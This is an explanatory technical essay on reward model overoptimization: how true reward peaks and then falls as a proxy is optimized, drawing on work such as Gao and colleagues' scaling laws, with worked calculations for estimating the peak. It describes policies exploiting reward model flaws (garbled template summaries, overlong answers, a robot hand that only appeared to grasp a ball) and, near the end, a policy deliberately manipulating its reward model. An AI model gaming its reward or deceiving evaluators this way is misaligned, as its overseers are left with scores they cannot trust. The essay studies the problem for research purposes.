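# Locating the Point Where True Reward Peaks When a Proxy Reward Is Optimized

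## Proxy reward, true reward and optimization distance

Reward model overoptimization happens when a developer optimizes an AI system too hard against an imperfect score of quality, called the proxy reward. The proxy reward rises throughout. The quality it is meant to measure, called the true reward, rises with it at first, then peaks and falls. This is an example of Goodhart's law, an adage from economics that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

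Developers of language models can rarely optimize what they want directly. Checking whether an answer is helpful or factually accurate takes a person time and care, and training needs far more judgments than people can supply. Developers therefore usually use a second model, called a reward model, to predict human preferences, and its predictions serve as the proxy reward. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes this approach.

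Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. Human labelers found that the summaries improved under lighter optimization against an early reward model. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* also includes summaries from beyond the peak, written by a model that the researchers had optimized much too far against the same reward model. Its summary of a post by a tenant whose fridge had broken a month before opens "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ends with an obscenity and a plea for "halp". Its summaries of posts about gymnastics, old scars and unemployment follow almost the same template.

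*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization as a regime in which more proxy reward strictly lowers true reward, so it starts at the peak. Overoptimization differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. Lambert points out in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his textbook on learning from human feedback, that an overoptimized model really does get better at the proxy. The problem is that the proxy doesn't exactly match the goal.

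Optimizing an imperfect proxy does not always make true reward peak and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant. Its score for every output is wrong, but it ranks them all correctly, so picking the top scorer does no harm. Whether optimization does harm depends on whether the proxy's errors favor the sort of output that optimization selects.

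### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Reward models usually learn from pairwise comparisons, and the procedure of Stiennon and colleagues is typical. Labelers read a post x with two candidate summaries and picked the better one. The researchers then took a language model that could already summarize, added an output layer that produces a single number r(x, y) for a summary y, and trained it to minimize

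loss = −E[ log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ) ]

where y₁ is the summary the labeler preferred, y₂ is the other one, E is the average over all comparisons, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts a difference in score into a probability. A lead of one point amounts to a prediction that labelers will prefer that summary 73% of the time, and a lead of three points to 95%. Only differences enter the loss, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written summaries averaged 0. For anyone setting a threshold this has an awkward consequence: a score of 2 from one reward model and a score of 2 from another need have nothing in common.

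Their reward model did well on the ordinary test, agreement with people. On summaries of news articles, the version with 6.7 billion parameters agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time, and labelers agreed with one another 66.9% of the time. But the researchers also tested deliberately poor summaries, and the same model scored a post's title written out twice higher than the title alone in about 42% of cases. They also added "What should I do?" to good summaries of posts that asked for no advice, and a smaller version, with 1.3 billion parameters, scored the altered summary higher about two-thirds of the time. The policy that wrote about the fridge was also trained against a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, and its summaries end in pleas for help. The same flaw may explain this, though the reward models may not have been identical.

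Average agreement on ordinary outputs says little about the rare outputs that a reward model badly overrates, and optimization makes those outputs common.

### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning

A developer optimizes the policy, which is the language model treated as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. The reference policy is the same model before optimization. Most of the evidence on the peak in true reward comes from two optimization methods.

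Best-of-n sampling does not change the model's parameters. The developer draws n outputs from the reference policy, scores each with the reward model and keeps the highest scorer. Raising n applies more optimization. The method is crude and requires a lot of computation at inference, but it performs well. OpenAI found that best-of-64 sampling beat reinforcement learning in WebGPT, its system for answering questions with a web browser.

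Reinforcement learning changes the parameters. The policy writes an output, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty for drifting from the reference policy, so that the full reward was

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

with π the policy in training, π₀ the reference policy and β the strength of the penalty. They gave two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the outputs similar to those on which the reward model learned its job.

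The best possible policy under this reward multiplies the reference probability of each output by e^(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If one output scores one point above another, the ratio of their probabilities increases by a factor of about 2.7 when β = 1 and about 22,000 when β = 0.1. A weak penalty therefore lets even small errors in the reward model dominate the result. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, showing that the gap between optimizing the proxy and optimizing the true reward grows as the proxy's error increases and as the penalty shrinks.

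Practice has shifted since 2020. In *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training, Lambert says an early recipe set a target for the drift and adjusted β during training to hold the policy there. Later recipes mostly fixed β at a small value, and several recent ones for tool-using agents, including those for the models GLM-5 and Kimi K3, drop the penalty altogether. Developers can still measure the drift without a penalty. Lambert adds that rewards from a verification function, such as a check of a final answer, are much less prone to overoptimization than reward models.

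### KL divergence and d

The standard measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized and the reference policy:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[ log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) ], with outputs y drawn from π

Optimization distance is the average logarithm of how many times as likely each output is under the optimized policy as under the reference, taken over outputs sampled from the optimized policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A policy whose typical output has become ten times as likely as before has moved about 2.3 nats, and an unchanged policy has moved zero. Measuring this distance takes little compute because it needs only the probabilities that the two models assign to the sampled text.

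Many of the results on the peak use the square root of this quantity, d = √KL, called the optimization distance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) adopted it because KL behaves like a squared distance. For small changes, doubling the change quadruples the KL and doubles d. Proxy reward also tends to rise roughly linearly with d, but not always. Monteiro Paes and colleagues showed that under the best possible policy, the gain in the optimized reward equals the penalty coefficient times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions, which need not follow √KL. The gain is exactly proportional to d if scores under the reference policy follow a normal distribution, but otherwise its plot against d is curved.

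For best-of-n there is a formula, which Stiennon and colleagues gave in a footnote:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

When all possible outputs are ranked by proxy reward, each has a percentile u from 0 to 1. The percentile of a single draw from the reference policy is uniformly distributed, while that of the best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1), which is concentrated near 1. The KL divergence between the best-of-n distribution and the reference policy is the average logarithm of that density, log n + (n − 1)·E[log u]. Since E[log u] is −1/n for the best of n draws, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

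| n | KL (nats) | d |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 |

KL grows only logarithmically with n, so best-of-n can reach only a small KL. Stiennon and colleagues took the fridge summary and the others shown with it from a policy at a KL of about 250. By the formula, best-of-n would need about 10^109 samples to reach that KL.

The argument assumes that no two draws coincide, and for years researchers treated the formula as exact without checking. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that in general it is only an upper bound. The paper's counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, under a reward that favors 1. Best-of-n can at most make the model output 1 every time, so the distance from the original model never exceeds log 2, or 0.69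 nats, however large n becomes. At n = 1,000 the formula gives 5.9 nats. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extended the bound to a wider class of models, including those with continuous outputs.

Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely output. Any particular paragraph of free text usually has a tiny probability, so the formula is nearly exact for long answers and moderate n. It can be badly off for one-word answers or multiple-choice questions, where a peak that the formula places at d = 2.4 may be much closer to the reference policy.

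A second mistake is to assume that a peak expressed in d for one method applies to another. Stiennon and colleagues found that labelers rated best-of-n and PPO policies with the same average proxy reward about equally good, but the PPO policy had moved further in KL. OpenAI reported that in settings such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. This doesn't show that best-of-n is safe up to n = 60,000, where its KL is also about 10 nats, because part of the KL in reinforcement learning comes from changes that affect neither reward. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare amounts of optimization across methods.

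### Why a threshold needs the peak

The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for accepting an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. With a reward model, this means choosing a score and stopping once the outputs reach it. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies the idea by maximizing one reward while keeping others, such as harmlessness, above a threshold. As a proof of concept, the paper sampled 20 responses per prompt from a small open model, scored them with a harmlessness reward model on a range from −36 to 0, and had GPT-4 judge them. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the responses that scored −12 or higher to be harmless. The paper concludes that a threshold of about −12 is sufficient and that choosing one is not especially hard, because it can be done by comparing scores with GPT-4's verdicts beforehand and refining the choice with human feedback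 if there is any.

That is too optimistic as a general method. The responses were sampled without optimization against the score, so the experiment only shows what a score of −12 means at d = 0. A strongly optimized policy may reach −12 by producing outputs that the reward model overrates, in which case the 90% figure no longer applies.

Proxy reward rises with d, so each threshold on the average proxy score corresponds to one stopping distance. Stopping at a "good enough" proxy score protects against over-optimization only if the threshold lies where true reward is still rising. Suppose true reward peaks where the average proxy score is 1.2. An agent that stops at 0.8 gains some true reward and would gain more by stopping at 1.0. Raising the threshold from 1.2 to 2.0 makes the outputs worse, even though the proxy score, the only number the agent can see, continues to improve.

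The threshold exactly determines the optimization distance for a satisficer that draws outputs from the reference policy until one passes the threshold. OpenAI notes that the KL divergence of this procedure is −log p, where p is the probability that a single draw passes. If one output in ten passes, the divergence is 2.3 nats (d = 1.5), and if one in 20,000 passes, it is 9.9 nats (d = 3.1). A satisficer with a high enough threshold therefore optimizes heavily.

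Setting the threshold very low is safe, but *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a theoretical study of simpler decision problems, points out that stopping early always gives up proxy reward and may also give up true reward. Someone who knew where true reward peaks could stop there, giving up only proxy reward, and could use the distance to that point directly as the target for the drift.

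This raises the questions of whether a developer can estimate the peak before optimization passes it, and whether an estimate from one model, training method or task holds for another. If estimates don't transfer, developers have to measure true reward for every new system, and the proxy was meant to replace that expensive measurement.

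## Experiments in which a large reward model plays the judge

Finding the peak requires measuring true reward at many different amounts of optimization. The differences between these measurements are small, so human judges would have to make many comparisons for each one. Researchers had therefore often noticed overoptimization without measuring it carefully. Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a large reward model, treated its scores as the true reward, and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They could then measure true reward using only some computation, and follow it well past the peak.

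### The design

The experiment copies the setting of InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model for following instructions. The prompts are varied instructions, and all the models belong to the GPT-3 family. The policy has 1.2 billion parameters in the main runs. The judge, or gold reward model, is InstructGPT's reward model, which has 6 billion parameters.

To train the proxies, Gao and colleagues had the policy write pairs of answers to the same prompt and always marked the answer the gold model scored higher as the preferred one. They made 100,000 of these comparisons and held back 10% for testing. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers left out two smaller ones that predicted the gold model's preferences barely better than chance. They also tried drawing labels at random, so that the lower-scoring answer was sometimes preferred when the scores were close, but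 this gave noisier results.

They then optimized the policy against each proxy, using both best-of-n and PPO, and tracked the gold and proxy scores. The PPO runs had no KL penalty, except in one set of experiments on the penalty itself. Since the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary, they shifted every model's scores so that the reference policy averaged 0. They also scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

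For best-of-n, they used a method from WebGPT that gets a whole curve out of one batch of outputs. Draw N outputs for a prompt and rank them by proxy reward, from 1 for the worst to N for the best. If someone picks n of them at random, the output with rank i is the best of the n with probability

w(i) = C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The formula holds because the other n − 1 outputs must all come from the i − 1 that rank lower. Averaging the gold scores with these weights estimates the true reward of best-of-n for every n up to N.

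The measurement takes a lot of computing. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the design with open models, using a gold model with 7 billion parameters, a policy with 1.4 billion, and proxies with 7 million to 1.3 billion. Writing and scoring 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours of computing on A100 graphics processors. The method also makes best-of-n curves look more certain than they are, because neighboring points share most of their outputs and so their errors are correlated. When n equals N, the number of answers sampled per prompt, each prompt contributes only one output.

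### Two fitted curves

Gold reward rose, peaked and fell under both optimization methods, though along differently shaped curves. Gao and colleagues fitted these two formulas:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the average gold reward, d is the optimization distance (the square root of the KL divergence), and α and β are coefficients fitted to the data.

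The formulas are easier to read after dividing by d, which gives the average gain in true reward per unit of distance. Under best-of-n, this gain starts at α and falls by β with each unit of distance. Under reinforcement learning, it equals α at d = 1 and falls by β each time d grows by a factor of about 2.7. So α describes how much true reward increases early on when the proxy is optimized, and β describes how fast the proxy stops being a useful guide. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n gives a gold reward of 0.8 at d = 1, 1.2 at both d = 2 and d = 3, and 0.8 again at d = 4, with the peak at d = α/2β = 2.5. The same values would put the reinforcement learning peak at about d = 55, so coefficients from one method can't be used in the other's formula.

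Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error, and the one for reinforcement learning can't be right near the reference policy, where its slope is infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) makes the slope finite, but the resulting formula extrapolated substantially worse. They also tried a power law, d(α − βd^γ), which needs a third coefficient. The best fits had a small γ, which makes the power law nearly the same as the logarithmic formula.

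*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* repeats the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and offers some theoretical support for the early rise in proportion to d. It includes a proof that if gold rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no policy at distance d can gain more than σ√2 · d. This bound limits how fast true reward can rise but doesn't explain why it later falls.

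Gao and colleagues offered an explanation for both coefficients, using a classification of Goodhart effects by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise. Choosing outputs with high proxy scores then means choosing partly for luck. If the true reward X and the noise Z are both normally distributed, each extra point of proxy reward brings on average

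Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

points of true reward. With as much noise as signal, half of every gain is real. This makes the climb slower, but true reward never turns downward, so noise of this kind can't produce a peak. Gao and colleagues took the difference between the slope of the proxy reward and α as a measure of it.

They attribute the decline, and so most of β, to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization produces outputs unlike anything the reward model was trained on. Suppose longer answers were always better in the training data. The reward model would learn to favor length, and the policy would keep writing longer answers after length had stopped helping. In other experiments with the same prompts, the researchers had seen optimized policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

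When Gao and colleagues presented the work on an online forum, a reader doubted that the effects separate so neatly. The team replied that the simple noise case can be separated but agreed that the rest is "a bit blurry." It seems safest to treat α and β as a good description of the curve and the mechanisms behind them as a hypothesis.

The formula for reinforcement learning also yields a prediction about retraining the reward model on fresh labels during optimization. Suppose a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each stage, and suppose that α and β stay the same and that distances add up. Each stage then gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and all k stages together gain

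d(α − β log d + β log k)

which is βd log k more than a single stage would. Retraining would thus offset the β term and leave the α term alone. Gao and colleagues didn't test this, and they expected it to fail once the stages became very short.

### Predicting beyond the data

A formula with two free coefficients can fit many curves that rise and fall, so a good fit by itself is weak evidence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. When they later ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, the formula predicted the gold scores well, which is stronger evidence for it.

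The test is good evidence, but only for modest extrapolation in d, because a sixtyfold increase in n raises d by only about 30%, from 2.4 to 3.2. Reinforcement learning often goes much further. In the PPO experiments of Coste and colleagues, KL estimates for some runs exceeded 150 nats, or a d of about 12.

The test for reinforcement learning was also less strict. The researchers fitted the curve to the early part of each run and compared it with the rest, but they had already seen complete runs when they chose the formula and had rejected alternatives partly because they extrapolated worse. Both formulas describe averages over many prompts, and gold scores for a single question fluctuate. Gao and colleagues saw visually similar curves in WebGPT's question-answering setting, but they fitted the formulas only in the InstructGPT setting.

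Surprisingly, the proxy scores were harder to predict than the gold scores, although they keep rising. Plotted against d, their curves looked straight but bend slightly downward, and a linear fit worked badly. Best-of-n would give a nearly straight line if proxy scores under the reference policy followed a normal distribution. The best of 4 draws would then average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 would average 2.51 and the best of 1,000 would average 3.24, which is between 1.29 and 1.33 per unit of d. One possible reason for the bend is that very high scores are rarer than a normal distribution implies.

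Fitting the gold formulas to the proxy scores didn't solve the problem either. The proxy curves bend early on and later grow roughly in a straight line. A formula that captures the early bend keeps bending, so the fits predicted scores that were too low at large distances. Gao and colleagues left a better account to future work.

This matters for anyone who sets a threshold as a proxy score, because even if they know the distance d at which true reward peaks, they can't reliably work out in advance what the proxy score will be there. Setting the threshold in d avoids this problem.

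### Best-of-n compared with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same result, and true reward both rises and falls more slowly as KL increases. Gao and colleagues attribute this to how the two methods search. Best-of-n stays close to the reference policy because it only chooses among outputs sampled from that policy, whereas each reinforcement learning update starts from the result of the last one. Without a penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d, the square root of KL, grows about linearly with training time.

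Best-of-n is also an unusually hard baseline to beat. Beirami and colleagues compared methods by their win rate against the reference policy at a given KL, and best-of-n came close to the highest rate any method could achieve. Reinforcement learning therefore had little room to do better.

The KL measurements may not match either, because researchers calculate KL from a formula for best-of-n but have to estimate it from samples for PPO. Coste and colleagues found the obvious estimator, which can even be negative, too noisy. They instead used half the squared log ratio of the two policies' probabilities, which is close to the KL when the policies are similar but can be inaccurate when they are not. They warn that this is another reason their KL scales for PPO and best-of-n differ.

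Most of the difference between reinforcement learning and best-of-n disappears when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward instead of KL. The remaining difference is that reinforcement learning at first needs more proxy reward to reach the same gold reward, but later peaks at a higher gold reward.

A small calculated example in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* suggests why best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning might resemble each other. The reference policy has an average true reward of about 0.31, and the proxy overrates two rare, poor outputs. Selecting the best of several draws by proxy score raises true reward to about 0.68 before it falls toward 0.10. Shifting probability toward high-scoring outputs, as reinforcement learning does under ideal conditions, raises it to about 0.67 and then lowers it to about 0.40 at the strongest setting reported. Both methods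 favor the outputs that the proxy ranks highest, so the same proxy errors affect both. If the proxy's largest error is instead on an output that is already common, true reward falls from the start under both methods.

### Does a KL penalty move the peak?

A penalty on KL distance from the reference policy is still the most popular form of regularization in training on human feedback as of 2026, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Ideally, the penalty would help the policy reach a higher true reward as well as slow its movement.

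Gao and colleagues found no sign of this. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size, using KL penalties of various strengths, and plotted gold reward against KL. The curves overlapped. A stronger penalty made a run settle at a smaller KL, but the gold reward there matched that of an unpenalized run at the same KL, so the penalty was in effect a form of early stopping. Penalized runs did have higher proxy scores at the same KL, so the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold reward.

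Gao and colleagues warned that the result might depend heavily on the training settings, and the forum discussion of the paper gives reasons to take that warning seriously. One reader had expected a penalty to behave differently from early stopping and was shocked that the gold scores matched while the proxy scores didn't. The two procedures must then be producing different policies that the gold model happens to rate equally. The reader argued that this couldn't hold for a very good proxy, because gains in its score would also raise the gold score. Gao and colleagues guessed that the extra steps a penalized run needs to reach the same KL "do something weird," possibly exploiting the proxy further in a way that would disappear with better reward models.

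Another reader asked whether the researchers had quantified the match between the curves. They hadn't, and were relying on the curves overlapping. They also had no data on how far a penalized policy was from an early-stopped one. They had seen the same behavior in other environments but had seen it fail under other settings, and they were less confident in this result than in the rest of the paper.

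PPO itself limits how far each update can move from the previous policy, which slows the growth of KL from the reference policy even when the explicit KL penalty is zero. Gao and colleagues didn't know why this limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty did.

Others have relied on the finding more heavily than this justifies. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says it probably matters little whether a developer uses an explicit penalty or stops at a KL threshold, so long as something limits KL. Coste and colleagues' experiments fit that view. With a single reward model and 25% of the labels flipped, they needed a penalty weight of 0.2 to eliminate the decline, and this reduced performance considerably. A penalty strong enough to prevent any decline can easily keep the policy from reaching the peak, just as stopping too early would.

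Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) present evidence on the other side in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They used an 8-billion-parameter gold model to judge summaries of Reddit posts, and compared ordinary KL penalties with a penalty whose reference they reset to the current policy at regular intervals. In theory, the resets should only weaken the penalty. Each round ideally multiplies the probabilities by e^(r/β), so after i rounds the total factor is e^(ir/β), the same as a single penalty of strength β/i would give.

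For a policy with 1 billion parameters, the resets gave a better curve of gold reward against KL than any fixed penalty did. Judged by the gold model, that policy's summaries beat the reference summaries 78% of the time with resets and 62% without. In one of the four models tested, the resets made no real difference (82.0% against 82.5%). Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gains to training that settles in regions where the reward model is more accurate.

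Gold reward therefore doesn't depend on KL alone. When Gao and colleagues varied the strength of one kind of penalty within one training recipe, the curve of gold reward against KL didn't change. But a different recipe can raise the curve, and the peak may then be at a different KL from the one estimated under the old recipe.

### What a synthetic judge leaves out

In the forum discussion, Gao and colleagues listed three gaps between a reward model and what people want. The reward model is less reliable on outputs unlike its training data. It captures the training data imperfectly. And the data may not reflect what people intended, because labelers sometimes prefer an answer that only looks good. The experiment includes the first two gaps but not the third, because it defines quality as the gold model's score.

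Gao and colleagues thought that most of the difficulty of giving an AI system the right objective plausibly lies in the gap between the gold model's reward and what people actually want, which their experiments leave out. They cite a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. If a gold model scored this as a real grasp, gold reward would rise and the experiment would record an improvement. The quality people care about could well have started to fall before gold reward peaks.

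Shared mistakes pose a similar problem. In the original experiment, the gold model and the proxies are the same kind of model. If both overrate confident answers, for example, optimizing for confidence raises both scores, and the gold score shows no decline. Gao and colleagues named correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not carry over to real settings.

A model's judgments also vary less than human preferences, which *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) lists among the limits of the synthetic setup. Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of their labels because, they report, human annotators typically agree with one another only 60 to 75% of the time. Random flips imitate the amount of disagreement, but real disagreement isn't random, and people may differ most on the subtle or persuasive answers that heavy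 optimization produces.

Recent work has the same weakness, more severely. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories. Smaller models chose between pairs of newly generated stories, and a 32-billion-parameter model was the gold judge. Some policies' gold ratings again peaked and then declined. One policy reached a gold rating of 803 on an Elo scale, the kind used in chess, but had dropped to 501 by training step 460.

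The gold judge learned from votes on Reddit stories, and on pairs it had not seen, it picked the story with more votes 79% of the time. People wrote all of those stories, so the figure is weak evidence of the judge's accuracy on stories from a heavily optimized policy, as Raychev and colleagues point out. Their main result reinforces this concern. Small judges that wrote out their reasoning were more accurate on human-written stories than judges that gave only a verdict, yet in seven of eight matched comparisons the policies they trained had a lower peak. Accuracy on ordinary stories was thus a poor guide to how small judges performed during optimization, and it is hard to see why it would be a better guide for the large one. A limited follow-up with a different model as judge was inconclusive overall.

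The last omission is deliberate manipulation of the proxy by the policy, which Manheim and Garrabrant call adversarial Goodhart. Gao and colleagues considered their 2022 models too weak for it and warned that their formulas might break down, perhaps abruptly, for models capable of it. This endangers a stopping threshold when someone fits the curve at small distances and relies on it at larger ones. If the policy starts to manipulate the reward model somewhere in between, the early data contain no sign of it, and the predicted peak could lie well past the real one.

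## Calculating the peak from a fitted curve

Once the coefficients α and β are known, the peak follows from setting the slope of the curve to zero. For best-of-n, R(d) = d(α − βd) has slope α − 2βd, so

d* = α / 2β, with height R(d*) = α² / 4β

where d* is the distance at which true reward peaks. For reinforcement learning, R(d) = d(α − β log d) has slope α − β − β log d, so

d* = e^(α/β − 1), with height R(d*) = βd*

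With best-of-n, true reward peaks when its average gain per unit of distance has fallen to α/2, half its starting value. With reinforcement learning, it peaks when that average has fallen to β.

In both cases, the position of the peak, d*, depends only on the ratio of α to β. Doubling every gold score doubles both coefficients and leaves d* unchanged, so the arbitrary scale of a reward model does not affect the result. The zero point still matters, because both formulas assume that the reference policy scores exactly 0.

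The maximum gold score is α²/4β, and it occurs at distance α/2β. The two are easy to confuse. Gao and colleagues' chart of predicted maximum gold scores has a caption that gives the formula for the distance, α/2β, instead of the formula for the score, and the conference version has the same caption.

### Errors in the coefficients

With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2 again, best-of-n peaks at d* = 2.5, with a height of 1.25 and a KL divergence of 6.25 nats. For large n, the KL divergence is about log n − 1, so the peak occurs at n ≈ e^7.25, or about 1,400 samples.

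Suppose a developer overestimates β by 10%, at 0.22. The estimated peak moves to d = 2.27, which is 5.2 nats, or about 475 samples. This cuts the recommended n by two-thirds. Such an estimate can still be good enough to use, because the curve is nearly flat around its peak and stopping at 475 samples loses less than 1% of the peak gain.

Errors in α/β matter more for reinforcement learning, because the ratio is in an exponent. An error of ε in the ratio multiplies the estimated d* by e^ε. If the true ratio is 3, the peak is at d = 7.4, or about 55 nats. A developer who estimates 3.3 will aim for about 100 nats and lose 5.5% of the peak gain, while one who estimates 2.7 will stop at about 30 nats and lose 3.7%. The same percentage error has a larger effect when the ratio is larger, so late peaks are harder to locate than early ones.

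### The cost of stopping early or late

Let x be the stopping distance divided by d*. Substituting d = xd* into the two formulas gives the share of the peak gain that remains:

best-of-n: x(2 − x)

reinforcement learning: x(1 − log x)

| Distance, relative to d* | KL, relative to the peak | Gain kept, best-of-n | Gain kept, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 91% | 95% |
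| 0.8 | 0.64 | 96% | 98% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 1.56 | 94% | 97% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 75% | 89% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 61% |

Under the reinforcement learning formula, stopping at half of d* keeps 85% of the peak gain, while stopping at twice d* keeps 61%, so overshooting by a factor of two is much worse than undershooting by the same factor. The gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times d*, and beyond that the policy is worse than the initial policy.

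This comparison depends on measuring errors as factors. If errors are measured as distances, the order reverses for reinforcement learning. Overshooting d* by half its value keeps 89% of the peak gain, while undershooting by the same amount keeps 85%. Factors seem the right measure here because an error in α/β multiplies the estimate of d*. They also match what developers experience, since without a KL penalty d grows roughly in proportion to training time, and overshooting by a factor of two means training about twice as long as needed.

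With best-of-n, the computation that sampling requires limits how much true reward a developer can lose by overshooting the peak. In the invented example, a developer who draws 60,000 samples per prompt instead of the 1,400 at the peak still keeps 93% of the peak gain, and reaching twice d* would take about 200 billion samples. Drawing only 100 samples keeps 94% of the gain with a fourteenth of the computation, which most developers would prefer to the peak itself.

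### Estimating the peak before reaching it

The examples so far assume small errors in the coefficients. The actual size of these errors depends on how much of the curve the developer has seen.

Close to the reference policy, the curve is almost a straight line with slope α and a slight bend determined by β. In the best-of-n formula, the bend comes from the term βd², which lowers the gold reward from 0.5 to 0.45 at d = 0.5 in the invented example. Measurement noise can easily hide a difference of that size. If a developer spreads a fixed number of measurements evenly from zero to some maximum distance and fits the formula by least squares, halving the maximum distance makes the error in β four times as large, and the developer would need sixteen times as many measurements to compensate.

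Suppose the developer takes 20 measurements of gold reward on the invented curve, each with an independent error of about 0.02. The standard error of d* is about 2% if the measurements extend to the peak and about 10% if they extend only halfway. The 10% error corresponds to a range of roughly 430 to 5,200 samples. Standard errors are likely to be larger for real best-of-n curves, because their measurement errors are correlated. Even so, a 10% error in d* reduces the gain by only 1%. If the best-of-n formula is right, data from the first half of the distance to the peak may be enough.

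The main risk in this calculation is assuming the wrong form for the curve. For example, the reinforcement learning curve with α = 3 and β = 1 agrees at d = 1 and d = 3 with a curve that uses log(1 + d) instead of log d and has α = 4.10 and β = 1.585. Between those points the two curves differ by at most about 2%, so few experiments could distinguish them. But the first peaks at d = 7.4 (55 nats) and the second at d = 4.8 (23 nats).

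Gao and colleagues could reject the log(1 + d) version because they had complete runs to compare it with. Someone trying to stop before the peak has no complete runs, at least for their own system.

Work on other training curves shows how much the choice of formula can matter. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes a 100,000 GPU-hour run in which an 8-billion-parameter model learned to solve problems with checkable answers. Its score leveled off near 0.65. A power law fitted to the data between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours predicted a ceiling of 1.0, and the same formula fitted from 5,000 hours onward predicted 0.74. An S-shaped curve predicted 0.645 from either range. Across three repeat runs of the training recipe, the S-curve's ceiling varied by at most 0.015. An uncertainty estimate based only on repeat runs would therefore have missed nearly all of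 the error that a bad formula can introduce.

These curves level off instead of peaking, and a ceiling is arguably easier to estimate than a turning point because the data approach it gradually. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared an S-shaped curve with a straight line, both plotted against the logarithm of computation. The two agreed well over the fitted range but diverged beyond it, and which one predicted better varied by run and benchmark.

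A sharp turn is even worse, because both of Gao and colleagues' formulas assume that whatever causes the decline already has an effect early on, so that β can be estimated from the first bend. That assumption fails if the policy starts exploiting a flaw in the reward model only late in training. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, studied a comparable case with a flexible formula that can fit curves with several changes of direction. They trained small models to add four-digit numbers. The trend changed abruptly at around 415 training examples, and they could predict the later curve only when they included runs with at least 720 examples. Even when they simulated the curve without noise, as if averaging infinitely many runs, they needed points up to at least 415, almost at the break.

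Using a more general formula and a different task, Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026) also concluded in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* that a curve can be extrapolated past a break only if the fitted points lie close to it. More measurements at small distances don't help.

Epidemiologists faced a similar problem in 2020. *Predictability* (Castro, Ares et al., 2020) fitted a simple model of infection and lockdown to Spain's active COVID-19 cases up to March 29. The model matched past cases well but gave only a 26% probability that the lockdown would produce a peak. Cases peaked around April 18, though this doesn't prove the forecast wrong, because Spain tightened the lockdown on March 30. A more informative test used error-free artificial data generated from the model itself. Fits to the growth phase were still compatible with widely different futures, and adding data didn't always narrow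 the range. The comparison with reward curves is loose because epidemics grow exponentially, which magnifies small errors, but the peak formula for reinforcement learning also contains an exponential.

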